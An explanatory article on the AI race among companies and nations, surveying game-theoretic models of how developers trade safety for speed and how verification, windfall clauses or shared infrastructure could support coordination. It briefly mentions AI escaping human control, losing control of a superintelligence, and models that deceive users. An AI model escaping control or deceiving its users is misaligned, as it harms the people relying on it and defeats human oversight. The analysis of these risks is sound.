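# The AI Race Among Nations and Companies, and Coordination Through Shared Infrastructure

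## What makes AI development a race

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments to build the most capable artificial intelligence. They compete over frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. An AI model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text, images and code. The strongest models can now write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their developers expect large profits and great medical and scientific benefits, but many of them also warn that AI could escape human control or help criminals carry out cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

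The heads of several leading AI companies say they would like to go slower. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Anthropic, meanwhile, was speeding up. The company let METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study its internal data for about eleven weeks, and METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported the main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in computing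 power as the cause, and its best guess was that Anthropic's own AI was helping to build the next AI. The doubling may hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Most of the year also came before Amodei's essay, so the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic changed course afterwards. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by a second METR team, found that publicly released models were also rapidly gaining the abilities that matter for AI research.

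Executives who call for a slowdown may not mean it. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show their appeal was a bid for rules that suit them. Or the executives may mean it but be unable to slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". An insincere company and a trapped one behave alike as long as their rivals keep going. Their behavior would differ only if each could be confident that its rivals had slowed down too.

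### Who is competing

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as a contest among three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. China has dozens of developers. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the food-delivery company Meituan all have their own model families. Gul describes these firms as competing with one another as fiercely as with the Americans. The number of Chinese developers complicates any agreement, because a deal with one or two of them would leave many others free to carry on, whereas the three American companies could all negotiate together.

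The Americans hold the lead, meaning the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. The entrepreneur Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), cites an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 65 points, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 62, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47. Part of that gap arose because Artificial Analysis made its tests harder in late October 2026. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. Index points do not convert neatly into months, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by about seven months on average over the past few years, and at times by only four.

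The race also involves the US and Chinese governments. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted at length in Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". The day after Amodei's essay, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). China's State Council set a goal in 2017 of making the country a world centre of AI innovation by 2030, though Gul sees Chinese efforts as aimed more at practical uses than at reaching human-level AI first. Neither government builds the leading models itself. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, points out that private corporations increasingly control the most advanced computing power and the direction of research. A government that wanted to slow down would therefore have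 to get its companies to slow down too.

### Why so few can take part

Building a frontier model takes large-scale engineering as well as science. To train one, a developer runs many thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a town. The processing power these chips supply is called compute. Qi explains that in a further stage of training, the model repeatedly attempts tasks in real or simulated software environments, receives feedback and adjusts, and that this stage takes up a growing share of the compute. The work also needs researchers and engineers, who are in short supply. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists talent among the things the companies are racing for.

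Companies spend most of this money before any customer pays them. Economists call this spending a fixed cost because it is the same whether the finished model has a thousand users or a billion. High fixed costs limit the number of competitors, which should make agreement easier. But they also push each company to move quickly, because it has to earn back what it spent before a rival wins its customers with a better model.

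Developers need fewer resources to follow the leaders than to lead. DeepSeek came close to the best American models with far less compute, partly through original engineering. Developers can also use distillation, training their own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through roughly 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The attribution is Anthropic's own, and Qi notes that the Chinese companies have not confirmed all the details, so outsiders cannot tell how much distillation contributed to their progress.

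### Races, dilemmas and hunts

Here, a *race* is a competition in which being first is worth so much that each party gives up something it values, such as safety, for speed. For example, when two newspapers hear of the same scandal and whichever prints it first will sell out, both editors skip their usual checks because a careful story a day late is worth little.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson deny that AI development fits the picture. They argue that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so fast that when the leader speeds up, followers tend to speed up too. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. If first place lasts only a few months, it isn't worth sacrificing safety for. The main reply is that AI has begun to help build AI, so a small lead could compound into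 a large one. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to hinder this. METR's finding, published six months after their essay, supports the idea of acceleration inside one company, but it doesn't show that the gap between companies is widening. Even Qi, who worries about such a gap, grants that there is not enough evidence for one yet. The size of the prize is still uncertain, but people will race for it if they believe it is large.

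A *coordination failure* is an outcome that every party likes less than one they could have reached by acting together. For example, if the front row at a concert stands up to see better, every row behind has to stand too. Everyone then has the same view as before but is less comfortable.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, distinguishes two of the reasons coordination can fail. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint. Two petrol stations on the same road would both earn more if both kept their prices high, but each can take the other's customers by charging a penny less. Each earns more by undercutting whether or not the other does, so both end up with their old customers and lower profits.

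In a *stag hunt*, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, but races if it expects the other to race. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but can each catch a rabbit alone. Similarly, two friends might arrange to play tennis at six in the morning, each glad to get up if the other does. If one suspects that the other will sleep in, staying in bed makes sense, even though both would rather have played.

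This difference determines what an agreement would need. The petrol station owners need a penalty for cheating, because a promise alone doesn't remove the temptation. The tennis players need only assurance, which states and companies get through verification, meaning checks that the other parties are keeping the agreement. People who think AI restraint is hopeless usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the game becomes a stag hunt once the danger of losing control of the AI is high enough relative to the gains from winning, with the threshold depending on the exact payoffs. Siegler illustrates the same hope with the yellow flag in Formula 1, which requires every driver to slow down and forbids overtaking. Drivers obey because the rule binds them all and everyone can see who breaks it. Siegler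 noted in August 2026 that AI had no formal agreement of that kind.

States also face a *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind. Similarly, a man who feels unsafe on his street might buy a large dog, and his neighbour, frightened of the dog, might buy a larger one. Both are then more likely to be bitten, even though they only wanted to be safe.

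The American measures of autumn 2026 could be read this way. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", and Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported a new body under the Director of National Intelligence. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already described losing the American edge as a national security threat. The Chinese commentator Mei (2026), in *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* ("From 'artificial intelligence' to 'superintelligence'"), concluded that the United States was turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. Mei's view may not be the Chinese government's, but it is the reaction Arbel and Tokson expect. They think talk of a race helps create one, because each round of investment gives the other side new evidence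 that the contest is real.

### What drives the competitors

The motives differ between a company and a state, and most competitors have more than one.

- **Profit:** the maker of the best model can win customers and investors until a rival catches up, and Amodei himself warns that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom".
- **Military advantage:** the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, has called military AI a race in which "speed wins".
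- **Prestige:** governments and founders want the standing that comes with being first, and the AI Action Plan holds up the American victory in the space race as the model.
- **Fear of a worse winner:** a developer may dislike the race and still join it, as Amodei does when he argues that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers.
- **Belief that others will not stop:** a company that expects its rivals to continue sees its own restraint as a loss of position that makes nobody safer.

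Good verification would directly weaken the last of these and the fear that someone worse will win, since a rival who has visibly slowed down is not about to win. It would do much less to reduce competition for profit or prestige, which go to whoever is ahead, however fast the race is moving.

### The prize and the public good

Some of what AI developers produce is useful to all of them. If a researcher found a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its users, every other company could use it too. Economists call such knowledge a public good because one party's use leaves no less for the rest and it is hard to exclude anyone. Each party would prefer that someone else pay for it, but rivals can still share safety knowledge and go on competing. They cannot share a prize that only one party can win, such as a decisive military advantage or control of a market, because whatever one side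 gains the other loses.

Evidence of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research would help the public judge the danger, but it could also show competitors how to go faster. Anthropic blacked out more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its broad conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check much of the evidence behind them.

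### Two meanings of shared infrastructure

Much of the hope for coordination rests on shared infrastructure, the costly facilities or supplies that several parties depend on, because machines are easier to count and knowledge is hard to hold back. The term covers two quite different arrangements.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is jointly owned and funded by a group of mostly European states. If countries set up an AI laboratory the same way, each member would pay for a share of one large data centre instead of the whole of its own. Scientists from every member country would work on the same machines and see what the others were running. Members could also deny computing time to anyone who broke the rules. These checks would cover only work done at the laboratory, so a member could still run a private project at home.

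Other infrastructure is shared only in the sense that rivals buy from the same few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced processors. Each is a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can restrict everyone downstream. Arbel and Tokson stress that knowledge leaks, but they count ASML's technology among the exceptions because its lead rests on industrial capacity, enormous investment and know-how that nobody can copy from a paper.

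Customers of the same supplier share costs without intending to, because their combined orders pay for factories that none of them would build alone. Sales records can show roughly who has enough chips to train a frontier model, but not what the buyer does with them. A common supplier also provides stronger leverage than a joint laboratory, and using it requires no one's consent, because the supplier, or a government with power over it, can refuse to sell.

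A government can use that power to enforce a common rule or to restrict a single rival, and the United States has used it to limit China's access to advanced chips. Such limits give buyers good reason to find other suppliers. In June 2026 Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which according to Gul it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Its popularity does not prove frontier capability and may be partly due to a low price. But each developer that learns to do without the common suppliers reduces their leverage and weakens any agreement that relies on them.

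## A model of developers who trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers in a race would give up for speed under a few simple rules. The eight-page paper began as a report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University and was published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Researchers have since extended or disputed it in many later models of the AI race.

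### The rules

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum *M*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

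A team that wins and avoids disaster gets a payoff of 1. A disaster leaves every team with 0, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, called *enmity*, measures how much the team minds a rival's safe victory. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins. At *e* = 0.4 losing to a rival is 40% as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 1 it is just as bad. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

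Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and *e* = 1. If both take every precaution, the stronger team wins safely and the weaker team gets nothing. The weaker team can win the race instead by cutting its safety to just below 0.7, which gives it almost a 70% chance of the whole prize. The stronger team then cuts its own safety to stay in front, and they keep undercutting each other until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither team can gain by changing only its own choice.

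### The leader's choice

To find that point, suppose every team can see every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up has to go below *s* − *D* to overtake it. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − *D*, the runner-up's chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the leader's chance of success times the value of that success to a loser. So the runner-up will overtake only if

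*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without provoking this, so it chooses

*s* = *D*/*e*,

or complete safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also arrive at it, as the special case of a broader model in which luck plays no part.

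In the example the gap is 0.3. With *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With *e* = 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its own safety level to 0.3, but it would then have only a 30% chance of winning safely. That is worth no more to it than a 60% chance of the leader winning safely, because it values the leader's win half as much as its own. If *e* is 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

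Only the gap and the enmity appear in the formula. Two brilliant teams running neck and neck are as dangerous as two mediocre ones.

Since capabilities are random, so is the gap. When capabilities range from 0 to 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). With *e* = 1, the leader's safety equals the gap, so the average chance of disaster is 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), or 2/3 for two teams, 3/4 for three and 5/6 for five. Extra teams add danger because they shrink the average gap between the best two.

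These averages are high partly because the range of capability is narrow. When capability runs only from 0 to 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the full gap between the best and worst possible teams. With a range from 0 to 2, the risk for two teams falls from 67% to 42%. Nobody has measured the equivalent of *M* for real AI companies, so the percentages are useful for comparing hypothetical races but not for forecasting real ones.

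### What the teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know no team's capability, not even their own. They thought this last case was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but had little idea how hard the problem was.

An ignorant team wins one race in *n* if everyone behaves alike. If it cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *M*, and a win is worth *s* × *e* more than a loss. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway. These effects balance at *s* = *M*/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. With two teams and *e* = *M* = 1, each chooses a safety equal to half its capability.

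The formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, capability from 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, capability from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, capability from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead may lose a race it was going to win by cutting safety. Armstrong and colleagues call the danger from knowledge an information hazard. They conclude that risk rises the more the teams know, but they also show an exception in the bottom row, where the teams are safer when everything is public than when each knows only its own strength.

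When capabilities are private, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader takes such risks whenever the runner-up is close. As *M* grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two teams are close, so public knowledge of capabilities becomes more dangerous than private knowledge.

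Adding luck to the race changes the comparison again. In the original model, the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let a higher score improve the odds instead, and find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when a small advantage almost guarantees victory. Otherwise, cutting corners improves the odds too little to be worth it, and a state that can see it is far behind tends to give up. They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and in 1961 it discovered that it had 40 to the Soviets' 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the true numbers might have prevented the race. They also describe the reverse case, in which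 the public launch of the Sputnik satellite showed the Americans that they had a close rival and set off the space race. Both cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

A developer can also unintentionally reveal its progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a hazard and decides whether to publish a warning. Laboratories that are further along are more likely to find such evidence, so a rival can also read the warning as a sign that the laboratory is doing well. That gives the rival a reason to invest sooner if it can still catch up, but discourages it if the lead is too large to overcome.

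### Sharing the winnings

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every version of the race, and people can change it, unlike luck or the difficulty of the problem. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study a more commercial method, the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Companies promise in advance to give away a large share of any enormous profits from AI. The winner then keeps less, and some of the money benefits causes the losers care about, so companies have less reason to mind losing.

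Let *t* be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Let *d* measure how much worse the companies think it is to donate the money than to keep it, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Bova and colleagues show that the clause multiplies enmity by

(1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*).

In the earlier race, with a gap of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster was 70%. If the companies pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own profits, enmity falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster to 40%. If they value the causes less, at *d* = 0.4, the same pledge lowers the chance only to 52%, and removing the danger would take a pledge of about 80%.

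The leader gains from this. Without the clause, it had a 30% chance of the full prize, worth 0.30. With the 80% pledge, it is certain to get a smaller prize, worth 0.68 to it when the good done by the donation is counted. The runner-up, who had expected nothing, gets 0.48. The leader would refuse only if *d* were above about 0.77, which would mean it cared very little about the causes. Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, because signing helps them avoid a greater risk of disaster.

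In their version the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company risks being the only one to give money away. They also find that companies that signed before knowing who was ahead would rarely want to leave once they found out, although the leader would want to weaken the terms. Enforcement is harder, because a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to obstruct the courts, as O'Keefe and colleagues pointed out. The model also requires a prize that the winner can divide and hand over, such as profits, so it does not apply to a race for a decisive military advantage.

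States could share technology instead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Its example is the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, under which countries that forgo them get help with civilian nuclear power. The leader has reason to offer such a deal only if its rival isn't too close behind.

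### When behaviour spreads by imitation

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that developers copy whoever is doing well, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team calculates its best choice. In the simulations, 100 developers race one another in pairs. Safe developers pay a cost in every round, while unsafe ones avoid it and move faster, typically one and a half times as fast. Every round brings a small income, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize, which the two share if they tie. An unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings. An inspector may also catch it in any round, in which case it loses that round's income. Some developers always play safe, some never do, and others start safe and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round.

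The length of the race decides which of these habits spreads. In one short race the prize is 10,000 and the finish is 100 rounds away, so the prize is worth 100 a round against an ordinary income of 4. Speed matters far more than anything else. Let *v* be the speed of an unsafe developer compared with a safe one, and *p* the probability of a setback. Two safe developers each get half the prize. Two unsafe ones also get half each, *v* times as quickly, but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Both are therefore better off being safe if 1 > *v*(1 − *p*), or

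*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

With *v* = 1.5 that means a risk above 33%. For safe behaviour to spread, however, it has to do better than unsafe behaviour against a mixture of both kinds of opponent. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, three times as much in all, and gets it *v* times as fast. Safety therefore spreads only if 1 > 3*v*(1 − *p*), or

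*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*),

which is 78% when *v* = 1.5.

When the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, all the developers would do better if all were safe, yet unsafe behaviour takes over. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone, and in a short race they think regulators should enforce safety only there. Above 78%, the danger is enough to deter unsafe behaviour. Below 33%, they argue, rules would do harm by delaying the benefits. That lower limit should not be applied to the public, because they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. Someone who shares the danger but cannot win the prize could reasonably want rules at a much lower risk.

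In a long race of a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round. Developers depend mostly on their ordinary income, and the chance that an inspector will catch them skipping safety precautions matters more than their speed. Safe behavior usually prevails, and it can spread even when the risk is so low that the developers would all earn more by being bolder. In that case, Han and colleagues would have governments encourage risk-taking. A regulator doesn't need to know the finishing date, only whether the finish is near or far, though even this is disputed for AI.

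More competitors make the short race worse. A single unsafe developer in the group is enough to take the prize, so the dilemma zone grows, and safe behavior no longer spreads on its own even when the risk is high.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a similar race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice one and a half, and the maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose the unsafe option about equally often at 60% and 90%, though they should have switched to safety somewhere between those levels if the thresholds from 2019 had applied. Their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

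Players were clearly more likely to act unsafely after their opponent had. The evidence for the title's claim, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safety, being behind made an unsafe choice more likely, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and only barely. The researchers turned to these patterns after their planned predictions had failed, so another experiment should test the patterns. The setback in the game also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the disaster that worries AI researchers would hurt everyone.

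### Where the assumptions matter

In the original race, each team makes one decision and only one team wins, whereas real companies change pace all the time and several can earn money at once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both firms earn profits until a disaster permanently ends those profits. A disaster can happen only once the better of the two firms' models gets ahead of the safety research.

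If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, they can slow to the pace of safety research, and it is no longer an equilibrium for both to race regardless of what the other does. In between, both outcomes are possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. This middle range runs from (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) to (1 − *g*)*a*, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, *a* is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *b* is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, so the firms can cooperate at lower levels of danger.

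Secrecy can undermine cooperation when firms can respond to each other. A firm keeps to the slower pace because its rival would notice if it sped up and would do the same. The longer the firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and in the middle range a long enough delay makes cooperation impossible. Knowing a rival's progress can therefore help sustain an agreement in a continuing race, even though a runner-up with the same information is tempted to gamble in a single race.

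A close race may also be less dangerous than one in which a state lags, although the formula *D*/*e* makes a tie the worst case. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, states can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. When the states are bitter rivals, the risk is greater if one is somewhat behind and can win only by cutting corners, and it falls if that state catches up.

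Under the score *c* − *s*, every precaution also slows its developer down. Some safety work has the opposite effect, because customers prefer a product that reliably does what they ask. But companies would do that work in any race, so the conflict between safety and speed remains for unprofitable precautions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) keeps this conflict and adds a budget that each firm divides between speed and safety. Larger budgets always bring powerful AI sooner. They also make it safer when there are few firms, because the firms spend enough of the extra money on safety, but they make it more dangerous beyond a critical number of firms. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that a seller of compute with enough market power can also influence how much safety its customers choose through the prices it charges.

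Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree with Armstrong and colleagues that more competitors generally mean more danger, but this doesn't hold in every model. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players push a risky activity towards an unknown threshold beyond which none of them may survive. Adding a second player creates the danger, but each further player makes the group less reckless. Even in the original model, extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

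Much of the result depends on the assumption that a disaster would strike everyone, so a company that quits the race gives up the prize without escaping the danger. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this is why firms in their model may keep racing even when they expect powerful AI to do more harm than good. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the related assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each side's own precautions protect it less, and both take fewer.

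Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two causes of racing: companies want to win, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. His model follows three laboratories from the point at which AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, they take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of that difference if it is removed before the other cause, and 65% on average over the two possible orders. But Gan took the racing speed and the 75% from an outside scenario and set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race that fast. The contest's large share therefore follows partly from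 his assumptions.

In Gan's model, laboratories that published every discovery immediately would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead by hurrying. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they release. Restraint by a single laboratory helps much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

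## Whether racing serves the racers

In most of the models above, the rivals are already racing and choose how careful to be. They could also decline to race. Whether declining is wise depends on what each rival expects from every combination of choices, and fairly small changes in those expectations change which game they are playing.

### How the payoffs decide the game

Suppose two rivals can each race or hold back. Holding back means developing AI carefully, so one of them still gets there first. The winner gets *W*, the loser gets *L*, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. The chance of catastrophe is *p*₀ if neither races, *p*₁ if one does and *p*₂ if both do. A lone racer always wins, and when both act alike, each wins half the time. A rival can then expect

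- (1 − *p*₀)(*W* + *L*)/2 if both hold back,
- (1 − *p*₁)*W* if it races alone,
- (1 − *p*₁)*L* if it holds back while the other races,
- (1 − *p*₂)(*W* + *L*)/2 if both race.

The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Restraint is always best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of winning and of losing | 100 and 20 | 100 and 60 | 100 and 60 |
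| Risk if neither, one or both race | 5%, 20%, 30% | 5%, 30%, 40% | 5%, 30%, 50% |
| Both hold back | 57 | 76 | 76 |
| Racing alone | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Holding back alone | 16 | 42 | 42 |
| Both race | 42 | 48 | 40 |

With the first set of numbers, each side scores higher by racing, whether its rival holds back (80 versus 57) or races (42 versus 16). Both therefore race and get 42 each, though they would have got 57 each if both had held back. With the second set, a side does better to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back (76 versus 70), and to race if it expects its rival to race (48 versus 42). If the risk of a mutual race then rises to 50%, racing against a racing rival gives only 40, less than the 42 from holding back, so holding back is better whatever the rival does.

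The payoff from losing matters as much as the danger. If losing is worth 20, a side whose rival races alone does best to hold back only when that race carries a risk above 43%. If losing is worth 60, the threshold falls to 24%.

The value of losing also determines how much trust a stag hunt requires. In the middle column, holding back is the better choice as long as the other side is more likely than not to do the same. If losing is worth 50 instead of 60, the game is still a stag hunt, but each side has to be about 89% sure that the other will hold back. Two governments could both prefer mutual restraint and still race because neither is that confident.

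Fernández Domingos and Han built a similar shift into their experiment. Two players who always chose safety could expect 59 points each over the whole race. Two who never chose it could expect 68 points each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback. If the chance of a setback was 10%, they could expect 61 points each and there was no dilemma, but if it was 60%, they could expect 27.

### The case for racing

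In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) attribute four assumptions to the view they oppose. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task, can be built soon. The second is that whoever controls AGI first gains a decisive advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. The third is that a nation's security depends on who controls it first. The fourth is that some other power is already racing or soon will be.

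If all four are true, losing is worth close to nothing. Holding back while a rival races then guarantees the worst result, so racing is better unless a mutual race is certain to end in catastrophe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced American officials, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first. Arbel and Tokson report that Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.". In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

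Racers also doubt that anyone could verify restraint. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner's argument that a treaty would be too easy to break, because a cheater could use AI to speed up AI research and gain a decisive lead within months. It also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence offers no model. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them and retaliate if an enemy fires first. But in Ash's view, building a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, amounts to firing it, so a country that kept its promise not to build one would have nothing to retaliate with.

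Some racers add that slowing down would do little to improve safety. Researchers may need more capable models, both to study and to do some of the safety research, so a pause would delay progress on safety as well as the dangers. It would also delay new medicines and economic growth.

A government could take the danger seriously and still conclude that it should build a superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which opposes a race, gives an example. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. Suppose it also regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. If it cares above all about its own survival, it will build, because 10% is the smaller risk.

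Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, put the reasoning into a model for RAND, the American research organisation where two mathematicians devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. Both pay a cost *c* if either accelerates. A country that accelerates against a slower rival raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

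(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a stag hunt if *c* is larger. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, the left side comes to 24. A shared cost of 10 leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, and a cost of 30 makes mutual restraint stable. But even a cost of 1,000 would not make restraint the best reply to a country that is already accelerating, because both pay the cost anyway.

In a longer version, each country keeps to one pace until AGI arrives and meanwhile earns money from lesser AI. Suppose *c* is 10, so that accelerating alone brings a net gain of 14 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each period, restraint is stable as long as careful development earns at least 1.6 more per period than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 14 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when both countries think AGI is close.

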